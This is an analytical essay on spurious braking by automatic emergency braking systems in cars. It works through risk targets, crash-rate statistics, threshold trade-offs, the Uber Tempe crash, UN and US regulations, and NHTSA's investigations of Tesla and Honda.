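*Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AEB system that learned from examples when to brake. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto put it into hundreds of thousands of customers' cars, where it could apply the brakes. Over more than a billion kilometres, Wang and colleagues report over 100 justified activations for each spurious one. The rate of spurious activations per kilometre also depends on how often the cars braked justifiably. If they did so once every 3,000 km, a ratio of 100 to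 1 would mean one spurious activation per 300,000 km; if once every 60,000 km, one per 6 million km. A system can also improve its ratio by braking in more borderline cases that labellers accept as justified.

Wang and colleagues found that people with different risk tolerances gave conflicting training labels close to the moment when AEB should brake. They trained a first model on the labelled examples, then removed labels near that moment that didn't match its predictions. This may make training more stable, but a manufacturer should not do the same with test results, because the borderline cases determine whether the system meets its limit.

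### Testing "globally at least as good"

ISO's 2019 document offers the French principle GAMAB ("globally at least as good") as one way to justify a target. Under this principle, the remaining risk of a new system must not be significantly higher than that of existing systems with comparable functions and hazards. Manufacturers apply it to all the hazards together, so they can release a system that increases one risk if it reduces others by enough.

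At the illustrative limit of one spurious intervention per 300,000 km, AEB could still increase the number of rear-end collisions. If all 30 million cars braked spuriously at that rate, they would do so 1.2 million times a year and cause 60,000 rear-end collisions, as many as already happen. Even if AEB prevented half of the existing collisions, the total would rise from 60,000 to 90,000. To keep the total at 60,000, AEB would then have to average 600,000 km between spurious interventions.

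The error comes from comparing the new collisions with all existing collisions rather than with those that AEB prevents. Betschinske and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest another factor to correct for it. Setting *P* at 1 also solves it in this example. At one spurious intervention per 6 million km, the cars would brake spuriously 60,000 times a year and cause about 3,000 collisions, far fewer than the 30,000 that AEB prevents.

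Even if automatic braking prevented as many collisions as it caused, people in the vehicles behind would be worse off because they would face more collisions. The principle allows this trade-off, so a manufacturer that relies on it should report the risk to following drivers separately.

ISO also mentions the ALARP principle, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. This is useful because it gives a manufacturer a reason to make a cheap fix even when the car already meets its target.

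### What an average can hide

Suppose that the metal bridge that sets off AEB affects every car of one model. The model has a million cars on the road, one in 30 of all cars. If 3,000 cars cross the bridge each day, about 100 of them are this model and brake spuriously, or 36,500 a year. The million cars cover 12 billion km a year, so a limit of one spurious braking per 300,000 km allows 40,000. The model meets its target, yet with a *P* of 0.05 it causes about 1,800 collisions a year on a single bridge. Engineers will not find the problem with a test fleet that never crosses the bridge, however careful their statistics are.

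ISO addresses this with a separate rule against systematically unacceptable situations. The model's braking at the bridge breaks that rule even though the model meets its target. ISO adds that what to do about a false alarm on the road needs a separate decision, even when the target is met. The rule is a good answer once someone knows about the bridge, but no practical test can show that there isn't another bridge like it. The 2022 edition therefore adds a clause on monitoring cars after release.

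Spurious interventions can also be concentrated in one vehicle. One bus produced 27 of the 63 recorded in London, while six of the 20 buses recorded no interventions at all. Gong and Wang could not tell whether the cause was the bus's sensors, its software or its route.

Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2022) criticise averages more broadly in *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets*. They argue that current methods often ignore driving conditions and differences between drivers, and don't require the test distance to include any particular scenarios. ISO's AEB example partly addresses this by suggesting a mix of conditions, with 35 percent of the driving at night and 5 percent in snow. But 5 percent of 900,000 km is only 45,000 km. If AEB never brakes spuriously in that distance, engineers can be 95 percent confident only that it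 does so in snow less than once every 15,000 km, a rate 20 times the overall limit.

Software updates create a similar problem, because the kilometres a fleet drove with the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. ISO expects the distance between unwanted events to rise as engineers fix problems and to drop when they add a feature. It tells manufacturers to decide before testing what will reset the distance counter to zero. They can reuse evidence from earlier projects, but they must justify doing so. Reuse is easier to justify after a change to the warning sound than after retraining a neural network, which may then react differently to any scene.

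Manufacturers can avoid some of the repeated driving by storing the original sensor data and running the new software on it. This shows whether the update would brake where the old version did not. The recordings become less useful if engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes on them, or if the new car has a different radar or camera. In either case, the manufacturer needs data from new driving, which it can collect by running the update on the road before allowing it to brake.

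## Comparing the assisted car with the unassisted one

A car with AEB is more dangerous than the same car without it if spurious braking causes more harm per kilometre than justified braking prevents. As an inequality, this is

*F* × *P* × *h* > *B* × *e*

- *F* is the number of spurious interventions per million km.
- *P* is the probability that a spurious intervention causes a crash.
- *h* is the average harm from such a crash, divided by the average harm from a crash that AEB prevents.
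- *B* is the number of times per million km that the unassisted car runs into the vehicle ahead.
- *e* is the share of those crashes that AEB prevents.

In an illustrative example, the unassisted car has 0.5 rear-end crashes per million km and AEB prevents half of them, or 0.25 per million km. If 1 in 100 spurious interventions causes an equally harmful crash, 25 spurious interventions per million km, or one every 40,000 km, would cancel that benefit. Someone who drives 12,000 km a year would experience one about every three years, which might not seem dangerous.

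The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Break-even per million km | One spurious intervention every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 40,000 km |
| AEB prevents 57% of crashes | 28.5 | 35,000 km |
| AEB prevents 34% of crashes | 17 | 59,000 km |
| The unassisted car has 0.14 crashes per million km | 7 | 143,000 km |
| 1 in 20 spurious interventions causes a crash | 5 | 200,000 km |
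| 1 in 1,000 spurious interventions causes a crash | 250 | 4,000 km |
| The crashes AEB causes do six times as much harm | 4.2 | 240,000 km |

*P* matters most because its plausible values cover the widest range. In the earlier calculations, braking that cut speed by 50 km/h caused a crash about 1 time in 20, while a 0.34-second pulse was almost harmless. *P* is also the term a manufacturer can change most easily, by limiting how hard and how long AEB brakes.

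The factor of six comes from American crash data for 2016 to 2020 in AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios*. In rear-end crashes between two passenger vehicles, there were about 3.4 deaths per 1,000 injuries on roads with a speed limit of at least 60 mph (97 km/h), and 0.6 on all other roads. If most spurious braking happens on motorways but most of the crashes AEB prevents are in towns, *h* could be well above 1.

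Because the terms multiply, modest errors in several of them can change the result greatly. Break-even is one spurious intervention every 6.3 million km if all the unfavourable values in the table are true, and one every 3,500 km if all the favourable ones are.

The inequality covers only rear-end crashes. It leaves out the protection AEB gives pedestrians and any harm from drivers relying on AEB and watching the road less.

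### How many crashes AEB prevents

The best-known term is *e*. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) pools data from carmakers and American regulators. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matches records of 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states. Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49 percent less often than cars without it. The reduction was 55 percent for crashes with at least a moderate injury and 42 percent for crashes with a serious or fatal injury. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB cannot always handle.

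In a newer study of about 12 million General Motors vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024, the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI, 2026) reports 57 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes, close to the 55 percent from PARTS. The two results are not independent, because General Motors also supplies data to PARTS, which the institute advises.

Some types of vehicle benefit less. In *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Cicchino (2023) found a 34 percent reduction for pickup trucks.

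Estimates for pedestrians differ much more. PARTS found 8.5 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, while UMTRI found 35 percent fewer pedestrian injury crashes. The newer General Motors cars in the UMTRI study may have better systems. Either reduction adds to the benefit of AEB, and these crashes are often severe.

The benefit also depends on the driver and the road. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined about 495,000 rear-end crashes and found that cars with AEB made up an unusually large share of the striking vehicles when the driver was older, the road curved or the surface was wintry. This suggests that *e* is low in those cases, although it does not measure effectiveness directly. On snow, the driver behind also needs more distance to stop, which raises *P*, so the harm from AEB may cancel its benefit at a much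 lower rate of spurious braking than on a dry road.

Track tests give higher figures. At 30 mph (48 km/h), four 2022 models tested by AAA avoided a stationary car in 17 of 20 runs, but at 40 mph (64 km/h) they avoided it in only 6 of 20. Automotive Fleet's *New Study Shows Automatic Emergency Braking Improves Crash Avoidance in 2024 Vehicles* (2024) reports that 2024 models avoided every forward collision at up to 35 mph (56 km/h). A car that passes every such test will still not prevent every crash on the road, where conditions include darkness, bends and vehicles that cut in.

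### Do other vehicles hit cars with AEB from behind more often?

Most of these studies have a blind spot for spurious braking. The researchers usually don't know how far each car has travelled, so they estimate its exposure to traffic from how often other vehicles run into it from behind. This method is called quasi-induced exposure, and it assumes that AEB does not affect those crashes. The estimated reduction is

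1 − (*a*/*b*)/(*c*/*d*)

Here *a* is the number of crashes in which cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead, and *b* is the number in which the vehicle behind hit them. *c* and *d* are the corresponding numbers for cars without AEB.

If spurious braking increases *b*, the harm appears as a benefit in the formula's result. Suppose AEB prevents no crashes at all, but its spurious braking makes other vehicles hit the car from behind 20 percent more often. The formula then gives 1 − 1/1.2, an apparent reduction of about 17 percent.

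To check the assumption, researchers need to know the distance driven. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) uses odometer readings from dealers and from the cars themselves. Nine manufacturers each supplied data on one small sport utility vehicle and one pickup truck from model years 2018 to 2023. Converted to kilometres, the results are:

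| Crashes per million km | With AEB | Without AEB | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits the vehicle ahead | 0.057 | 0.137 | 58% fewer | 50% fewer |
| Vehicle behind hits the car | 0.241 | 0.276 | 12% fewer | 6% fewer |

The adjustment accounts for model year, state, calendar year and whether the car belonged to a fleet. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 6 percent reduction runs from 1 to 10 percent. In a second version of the analysis, which treated each vehicle separately, the interval runs from a 14 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase.

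These figures allow a rough test of the inequality that does not require *F* or *P*. AEB prevented about 0.068 crashes per million km. A 3 percent increase in crashes from behind would add about 0.008, or an eighth as many. To cancel the benefit, AEB would have to make other vehicles hit the car from behind about 25 percent more often. This is the best available evidence that AEB, as sold in these models, prevents more rear-end crashes than it causes.

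Confounders could hide part of the harm. PARTS had no data on drivers' age or sex, the roads they used or the weather. Careful drivers may be more likely to buy AEB, and they may get hit from behind less often because they brake more smoothly. The adjustment also did not include the vehicle model, so part of the comparison may be between sport utility vehicles and pickups. Adjustment removed half of the raw difference in crashes from behind, and better data might remove the rest or reverse it.

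An older study did find an increase. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared American crash rates from 2010 to 2014. For the warning alone and for the warning with AEB, which were optional, the comparison was with the same models without them. Low-speed AEB was standard on the two Volvo models in the study, so Cicchino compared those with other luxury midsize cars and sport utility vehicles that lacked it:

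| System | Car hits the vehicle ahead | Vehicle behind hits the car |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27% less often | 13% less often |
| AEB at up to 19 mph (31 km/h), without a warning | 43% less often | 12% less often |
| Warning and AEB at higher speeds | 50% less often | 20% more often |

A 20 percent increase in the crash rates from the mileage data would add 0.055 crashes per million km and cancel about four-fifths of the benefit. This estimate mixes data from different cars and years.

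Spurious braking is only one possible explanation for the increase in cars being hit from behind. A car can also be hit after braking justifiably, such as when it stops just in time behind a queue. Cicchino also measured rates per insured year, so buyers who drove more than average would have more crashes of every kind. None of these explanations easily accounts for the opposite result with the warning and the low-speed system. Perhaps AEB at higher speeds did cause extra crashes in those early cars and manufacturers have since improved it, but neither study can settle this.

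The risk of being hit from behind should also fall as more of the following cars get AEB. CollisionWeek reported in September 2025 on research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that AEB reduced the crashes that result when drivers brake suddenly at red-light cameras to avoid a fine. A following car with AEB can probably also react when the car ahead brakes spuriously because its own AEB has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle.

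### Choosing a threshold

AEB brakes when its estimate of the danger passes a threshold. If designers raise the threshold, the car brakes spuriously less often but misses more emergencies. The next table gives four invented settings for a car that would have 0.5 rear-end crashes per million km without AEB. The last two columns add the crashes that AEB fails to prevent to the ones it causes.

| Setting | Spurious interventions per million km | Crashes prevented | Total crashes if *P* is 1 in 100 | Total crashes if *P* is 1 in 20 |
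|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 20 | 70% | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| Moderate | 5 | 60% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Strict | 1 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Very strict | 0.1 | 30% | 0.35 | 0.36 |

If *P* is 1 in 100, all four settings are safer than the unassisted car, but the eager one causes 40 percent more crashes than the moderate one. Being safer than the unassisted car is therefore a poor design target, and designers need to compare each setting with the next. Moving from strict to moderate adds four spurious interventions per million km and prevents another 0.05 crashes, so the change is worthwhile only if fewer than 1 in 80 spurious interventions cause a crash. If *P* is 1 in 20, the strict setting is best.

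The threshold can also affect how drivers behave. In a 2019 simulator experiment, drivers had nine encounters with an AEB system that either worked perfectly, gave false alarms or missed harmless hazards. The system then failed to detect a pedestrian in the road. Drivers who had learned to expect misses avoided the pedestrian better than those who had experienced false alarms or a perfect system.

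This supports a strict threshold, since drivers stayed more alert when they knew the system could miss things. The effect may be weaker in real cars, because an attentive driver brakes before AEB needs to, so most drivers never find out that their system would have missed something. A designer cannot count on drivers learning from rare, unnoticed misses what simulator drivers learned from nine encounters.

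### Braking earlier and more gently

Mobileye, which supplies cameras and software for driver assistance, has proposed a way to ease the trade-off. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) argues that AEB brakes so late and so hard that a false alarm is frightening and could cause a rear-end crash. Manufacturers therefore accept more misses to keep false alarms extremely rare. Some also switch AEB off at high speed, where false alarms are most dangerous.

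They also object to using time to collision as the trigger. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 3 centimetres behind another travelling at 9.99 m/s. The time to collision is 3 seconds, so an AEB that acts at 2 seconds does nothing, even though the driver could not stop in time if the car ahead braked.

Their alternative, automatic preventive braking, starts braking as soon as the gap would be too short if the vehicle ahead braked hard. It builds up slowly and ends when the gap is safe again. Because a false alarm would then do less harm, designers could use a lower threshold and miss fewer real dangers.

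If preventive braking is assumed to build up by 2 m/s² each second to a maximum of 4 m/s², a car braking for a false obstacle loses 3.6 km/h in the first second. AEB with the build-up and 0.9 g limit in the ISO example would slow it by about 22 km/h in the same time.

However, the system has to brake much sooner. To stop from 80 km/h for a stationary car, it has to start braking 83 metres away, compared with 34 metres for AEB. At that distance the sensors provide less evidence, and the driver may be about to brake anyway. The car would therefore intervene far more often, including when nothing is wrong. *F* rises while *P* falls, and the total harm depends on which changes more.

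Frequent gentle braking could also teach drivers to leave the braking to the car, as adaptive cruise control does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that their system would eliminate about 99 percent of front-to-rear crashes, but they assume that it fails in fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous situations and did not measure this rate on the road. Their argument about the harm from a false alarm is stronger because it doesn't depend on that estimate.

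### The Uber crash in Tempe

Measures against false braking contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian hit by an experimental Uber car in 2018. The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second after it detected an emergency. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the test driver could take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

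After the second had passed, full braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had designed the software to sound a warning and slow the car gradually in that case, instead of braking as hard as possible to reduce the impact speed. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in AEB whenever its own software was driving.

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 km/h, about the speed of the Uber car, and is 1.2 seconds from a pedestrian. If it immediately brakes at 7 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at 26 km/h. If it waits one second first, it hits at 65 km/h. The same delay would do little harm if the car had recognised the pedestrian five seconds ahead, because it would still have time to stop.

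Uber's design relied on the test driver, who was looking at a phone. The argument for grading missed braking low has the same weakness, because it also relies on the driver to be paying attention. The Uber car also differed much more from an unassisted car than a car with ordinary AEB does, because the software did all the driving and the test driver only supervised.

### Can prevented crashes offset the ones AEB causes?

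Even if AEB clearly prevents more harm than it causes, people disagree about whether the benefit can justify the harm. Those who accept netting, which the principle "globally at least as good" allows, compare the total harm with and without AEB. Suppose AEB prevents 0.25 crashes per million km and causes 0.05. A rule against accepting the caused crashes in exchange for the prevented ones would keep AEB off the road and result in 0.20 more crashes per million km.

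One objection is that the victims of spurious braking are different people from those AEB protects, made no mistake and never agreed to the risk. Most people also consider it worse to cause an injury than to fail to prevent one.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because every driver is sometimes in front and sometimes behind. Suppose half of all cars have AEB with the figures above, and each car is equally likely to be ahead or behind. Per million km, a driver without AEB is hit from behind 0.125 fewer times, because some of the cars behind have AEB, and runs into a spuriously braking car 0.025 more times. Even drivers without AEB therefore avoid five times as many collisions as spurious braking causes them.

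The averages do not hold for everyone. A motorcyclist who hits a braking car is likely to suffer much worse injuries than a car driver would. Someone who often has to follow closely in dense traffic faces more of the risk than someone who drives on empty roads.

The other objection comes from how ISO 26262 works. As *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) describes it, assessors grade each hazardous event separately, so they give no credit for crashes that the same function prevents elsewhere. This makes sense for faults that engineers can fix. If a software error causes full braking on an empty motorway, the manufacturer should correct it no matter how many crashes AEB prevents.

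The two sides are partly answering different questions. The net effect is the right basis for deciding whether cars should have AEB, but a poor one for deciding how carefully to build it, because a large benefit would then excuse spurious braking that a manufacturer could cheaply avoid. Grading each hazard separately prevents this, but it can also lead engineers to make AEB brake so rarely that more people die in crashes it could have prevented.

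### A limit for each kind of injury

Warg and colleagues proposed a different way to add up risks as part of ESPLANADE, a Swedish research project on the safety of automated driving. A manufacturer would set a quantitative risk norm instead of rating each hazardous event. The norm is a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths. It can also limit events that injure nobody, such as forcing another driver to brake hard.

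Engineers then divide all possible incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out. For example, they might separate collisions with pedestrians below 10 km/h from faster ones. Each type gets a safety goal with a maximum frequency, and for every consequence class *j*, the contributions of all the types must satisfy

Σ *f*ⱼₖ < *L*ⱼ, summed over all incident types *k*

Here *f*ⱼₖ is how often incidents of type *k* lead to consequence *j*, and *L*ⱼ is the limit for that consequence.

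Suppose the limit is 2 severe injuries per billion km, and 1 in 100 slow impacts from behind and 1 in 10 fast ones cause a severe injury. If the safety goals allow at most 50 slow and 10 fast impacts per billion km, these would cause up to 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 severe injuries. The remaining 0.5 would have to cover all other severe injuries, such as those to passengers when the car brakes.

When hazards are graded one by one, many small risks can each look acceptable and still add up to a large one. This method solves that problem. It also lets a manufacturer set a separate limit for crashes in which the car is hit from behind, so that benefits to other people cannot hide them. But it requires evidence about very rare events, and Warg and colleagues leave open how safe is safe enough.

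The norm was designed for self-driving cars, which are responsible for all of their driving. To use it for AEB, a manufacturer would have to decide whether missed braking counts towards the limit. If it does, crashes that began with an inattentive driver count against AEB. If it doesn't, the norm covers only the harm that AEB adds, which includes missed braking only where drivers have come to rely on the system.

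## Legal requirements and investigations of failures on the road

Engineers usually grade spurious braking higher than missed braking, but the laws on AEB contain many tests of whether a car brakes for a real target and few of whether it brakes needlessly. Authorities deal with spurious braking mostly after a car goes on sale, by investigating complaints and seeking a recall if they find a defect.

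A practical reason for this is that a test team can find out in a day whether a car stops for a dummy pedestrian, but checking a rate of spurious braking took 900,000 km of driving in the earlier example.

### UN Regulations 152 and 131

UN Regulation 152 sets requirements for AEB in cars and vans in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. AEB must work at speeds from at least 10 to 60 km/h and demand a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² when a collision is imminent. The regulation allows some collisions. For instance, a car that approaches a stationary car at 60 km/h may still hit it at up to 35 km/h.

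If AEB can predict the collision early enough, it has to warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking begins. Many drivers need longer than that to react, so AEB will often start braking before they do.

The regulation requires manufacturers to design AEB to avoid braking when there is no risk of an imminent collision. An assessor checks how they have done this, including in situations such as a turn at a junction or a bend with roadside barriers. The regulation does not set a maximum rate of spurious braking.

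A warning lamp must light if AEB fails, even if the cause is a blocked or misaligned sensor rather than an electrical fault. A manufacturer may provide an off switch, but using it must take at least two deliberate actions. The switch must not work above 10 km/h, and AEB must come back on the next time the car is started.

UN Regulation 131 covers buses and heavier goods vehicles. Its 01 series of amendments defines emergency braking as a demand for a deceleration of at least 4 m/s². It also has a physical test for false reactions, in which the vehicle drives at 50 km/h between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart and must neither warn nor brake. As with cars, the driver gets a warning if AEB fails, and a system that the driver has switched off comes back on at the next start. A later series of amendments is stricter and also covers pedestrians.

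The United States still has no equivalent rule for heavy trucks. The Department of Transportation's July 2026 agenda lists only a plan to publish a supplemental proposal, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging are on DOT’s to-do* (2026).

### The American standard for cars

The American rule for cars is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which NHTSA adopted in 2024. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* applies it to vehicles of up to 4,536 kg (10,000 pounds) built from September 2029. In these tests, the car must not touch the target at all:

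| Target | Car's speed if the driver does not brake | Car's speed if the driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 10 to 80 km/h | 70 to 100 km/h |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h | 70 to 100 km/h |
| Vehicle 12 to 40 m ahead that brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | 10 to 60 km/h | Not tested |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10 to 50 km/h | Not tested |
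| Pedestrian standing in the road | 10 to 55 km/h | Not tested |
| Pedestrian walking along the road | 10 to 65 km/h | Not tested |

When the test includes driver braking, the tester applies the pedal about one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g without AEB. Some pedestrian tests take place in the dark. AEB also has to work at speeds up to 145 km/h when the car is approaching another vehicle and 73 km/h when it is approaching a pedestrian, although the highest test speeds are lower.

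In one of the hardest tests, the car follows another vehicle at 80 km/h with a gap of 12 metres, or 0.54 seconds, and the vehicle ahead brakes. If that vehicle immediately decelerated at 0.5 g, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² would have to start braking within about 1.4 seconds to avoid a collision. Sini and Violante excluded a 12-metre gap as misuse when they graded missed braking, but this standard requires AEB to handle one.

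The car has to check continuously for malfunctions, including poor performance caused only by a blocked sensor. It must light a warning lamp if AEB can no longer meet the standard, or if AEB reduces its own performance below the standard, for instance because sunlight has blinded its camera. This is close to the safety goal for silent loss, since the standard allows AEB to fail as long as the driver knows.

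Unlike Regulation 152, the standard bans an ordinary off switch. Manufacturers may provide one for police vehicles, and the standard also allows AEB to switch off in a few situations, such as when the driver selects tow mode. A driver whose car often brakes without reason would therefore have to put up with the braking or get the car repaired.

### How the no-contact tests affect spurious braking

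A car that meets FMVSS 127 cannot use some of the limits that make spurious braking less dangerous. In ISO's example, AEB works only up to 80 km/h and reduces speed by at most 50 km/h. Both limits are compatible with Regulation 152's requirement for a stationary car, because a car approaching one at 60 km/h needs to slow by only 25 km/h. FMVSS 127 requires AEB to work at up to 145 km/h, and a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 80 km/h has to come to a complete stop without the driver's help.

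Without the 50 km/h limit, spurious braking can bring the car to a standstill, which raised the grade from ASIL C to ASIL D in the rear-end calculation. Developing the perception software to ASIL D would be very hard. Letting AEB brake to a standstill only when the radar and camera agree would be more realistic, but in the dark the camera may be late to recognise a pedestrian, and waiting for it could make the car fail the test.

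### Manufacturers' objections to the no-contact tests

Manufacturers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. They also asked for repeat runs, so that a car could pass with, for example, five successes out of seven. NHTSA refused both requests in November 2024 (NHTSA, 2024).

The first request would have changed little at high speed. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs about half a metre to slow from 10 km/h to a stop. At 80 km/h it covers that distance in 0.02 seconds, so AEB could start braking only that much later.

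Repeat runs make a bigger difference. A car that avoids the target in 95 percent of runs has a 99.6 percent chance of avoiding it in at least five runs out of seven, but only a 70 percent chance of avoiding it in all seven. To have a 99.6 percent chance of avoiding it in all seven, a car could hit the target in no more than about one run in 1,900.

The simplest way to become that reliable is to brake earlier. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, pointed to NHTSA's tests of three vehicles, in which the time to collision at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If it varied that much at 80 km/h, a car that only just stopped in one run could hit the target at 26 km/h in another. A designer who wants a car to pass every time has to allow for this variation by making AEB brake sooner, which also causes more spurious braking.

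NHTSA replied that manufacturers control how much their own cars vary, and that the standard does not specify when AEB should brake. It also argued that the tests were practicable, because one 2023 model that cost less than the average new car had avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, although not in every run of the hardest test. In tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target in every run rose from 10 percent for 2023 models to 56 percent for 2024 models.

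NHTSA added that the law lets it set standards that force manufacturers to develop new technology. This is a good answer to the claim that most current cars would fail, but does not explain how manufacturers would make them pass.

### Whether two tests for false activation are enough

FMVSS 127 has only two tests for spurious braking, which it calls false activation. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate 25 millimetres thick, like those road crews use to cover trenches. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary vehicles 4.5 metres apart. AEB fails if it adds 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) or more of deceleration to that from the driver's own braking.

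The standard limits how hard AEB may brake in these tests but not for how long. A car that brakes at 0.24 g for four seconds would lose 34 km/h and pass. In ISO's 340-millisecond example, AEB may brake harder than 0.25 g if the braking is brief. That car would fail the American test after about 0.16 seconds, when it had lost less than 1 km/h, although the driver behind would probably prefer its brief braking to four seconds at 0.24 g.

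The test conditions also exclude many likely causes of spurious braking. Testers use a dry, even surface without debris, in daylight and away from a low sun. They are not allowed to drive the car under bridges, signs or gantries, so a car that brakes at every metal bridge could pass.

When NHTSA proposed the two tests in 2023, it described them as a baseline and expected manufacturers to do much more, since they have strong reasons of their own to avoid false braking. Manufacturers replied that the no-contact tests would undo their work to prevent false braking. The Alliance warned in 2024 that cars would brake well before other drivers expected and get hit from behind. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that after NHTSA refused most of the industry's requests, the Alliance's president said the decision would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate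 drivers".

The manufacturers are right that the standard favors AEB that brakes more readily, because this helps a car in a long list of tests and risks failing only two. But adding a third or fourth track test for spurious braking would not help much, because designers could make the car pass each one without reducing spurious braking elsewhere. A limit on the rate of spurious braking, with evidence from silent operation in customers' cars, would address the problem more directly.

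### The proposal to wait until 2031

The Alliance challenged FMVSS 127 in a federal appeals court on 17 January 2025. Three days later the new administration froze pending regulations, and at the end of February the court put the case on hold. It was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying the automatic emergency braking mandate by two years. Major manufacturers would have until September 2031 instead of September 2029, and small manufacturers until September 2032 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The September 2029 date stays in force unless NHTSA makes the proposal final.

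NHTSA had changed its view of the technology since 2024. Its administrator said AEB had "not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that AEB still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

The proposal would also create a procedure for checking that AEB detects malfunctions and alerts the driver. Manufacturers asked for one in 2024, but NHTSA refused because it considered the requirement clear enough. In the same docket, NHTSA-2026-2476, the agency is asking for data on false braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking. These data could show whether another test is needed in addition to the two false-activation tests. The public has 60 days from official publication to comment.

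Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) opposes the delay. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the group finds the delay especially confusing because the same department is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

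New cars would still have AEB during the delay. Twenty manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to put it on nearly all American vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The harm from waiting is the crashes that better systems would have prevented, minus any they would have caused by braking unnecessarily.

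### The Tesla investigation

American law also lets NHTSA investigate defects in cars already on the road, whether or not a specific standard applies. The agency's best-known investigation of spurious braking began on 16 February 2022, when NHTSA (2022) opened a preliminary evaluation of the 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, an estimated 416,000 cars at the time. NHTSA had received 354 complaints and no reports of crashes.

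The investigation lasted more than four years and grew to cover 695,000 cars. NHTSA (2026) closed it on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. The public announcement came on 2 July (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

According to the closing document, the braking happened only while adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driving systems was on, and did not come from AEB. Evidence from this case therefore applies to AEB only indirectly.

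In a typical complaint, a car at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. Some of Tesla's data were consistent with a link to its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

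NHTSA gave several reasons for closing the case:

- It had identified no collisions or injuries.
- The braking did not bring following vehicles close enough to cause a collision.
- Tesla had released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce unexpected braking.
- Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 by the time of closure.

Harder braking leaves less room for the car behind. If the driver behind reacts after 1.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², the gap would shrink by 3.7 metres when the Tesla loses 20 mph in three seconds, and by 12 metres when it loses 20 mph in one second. At 110 km/h, a car 0.6 seconds behind has a gap of 18 metres, so it would not hit the Tesla in either case. If its driver took two seconds to react, it would hit the Tesla in the one-second case.

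NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect existed, and it can reopen the matter.

### The Honda investigations

Honda's case is about AEB itself, which the company calls the Collision Mitigation Braking System. NHTSA began examining about 1.7 million vehicles in February 2022. In April 2024 it widened the scope to about 3 million vehicles, including the Accord and CR-V, and moved to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can demand a recall. Carrier Management (2024) reports 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries.

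NHTSA received 1,294 complaints directly, so the larger figure probably includes reports from Honda. Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system and its limitations. Many customers said dealers could not reproduce the problem or told them it was normal.

There were 46 more injury incidents than crashes, so at least 46 incidents involved a reported injury but no crash. These reports are allegations, and the injuries may have been minor. The reports are still evidence against ISO's calculation of an acceptable rate, which assumes that spurious braking causes no accidents other than rear-end collisions.

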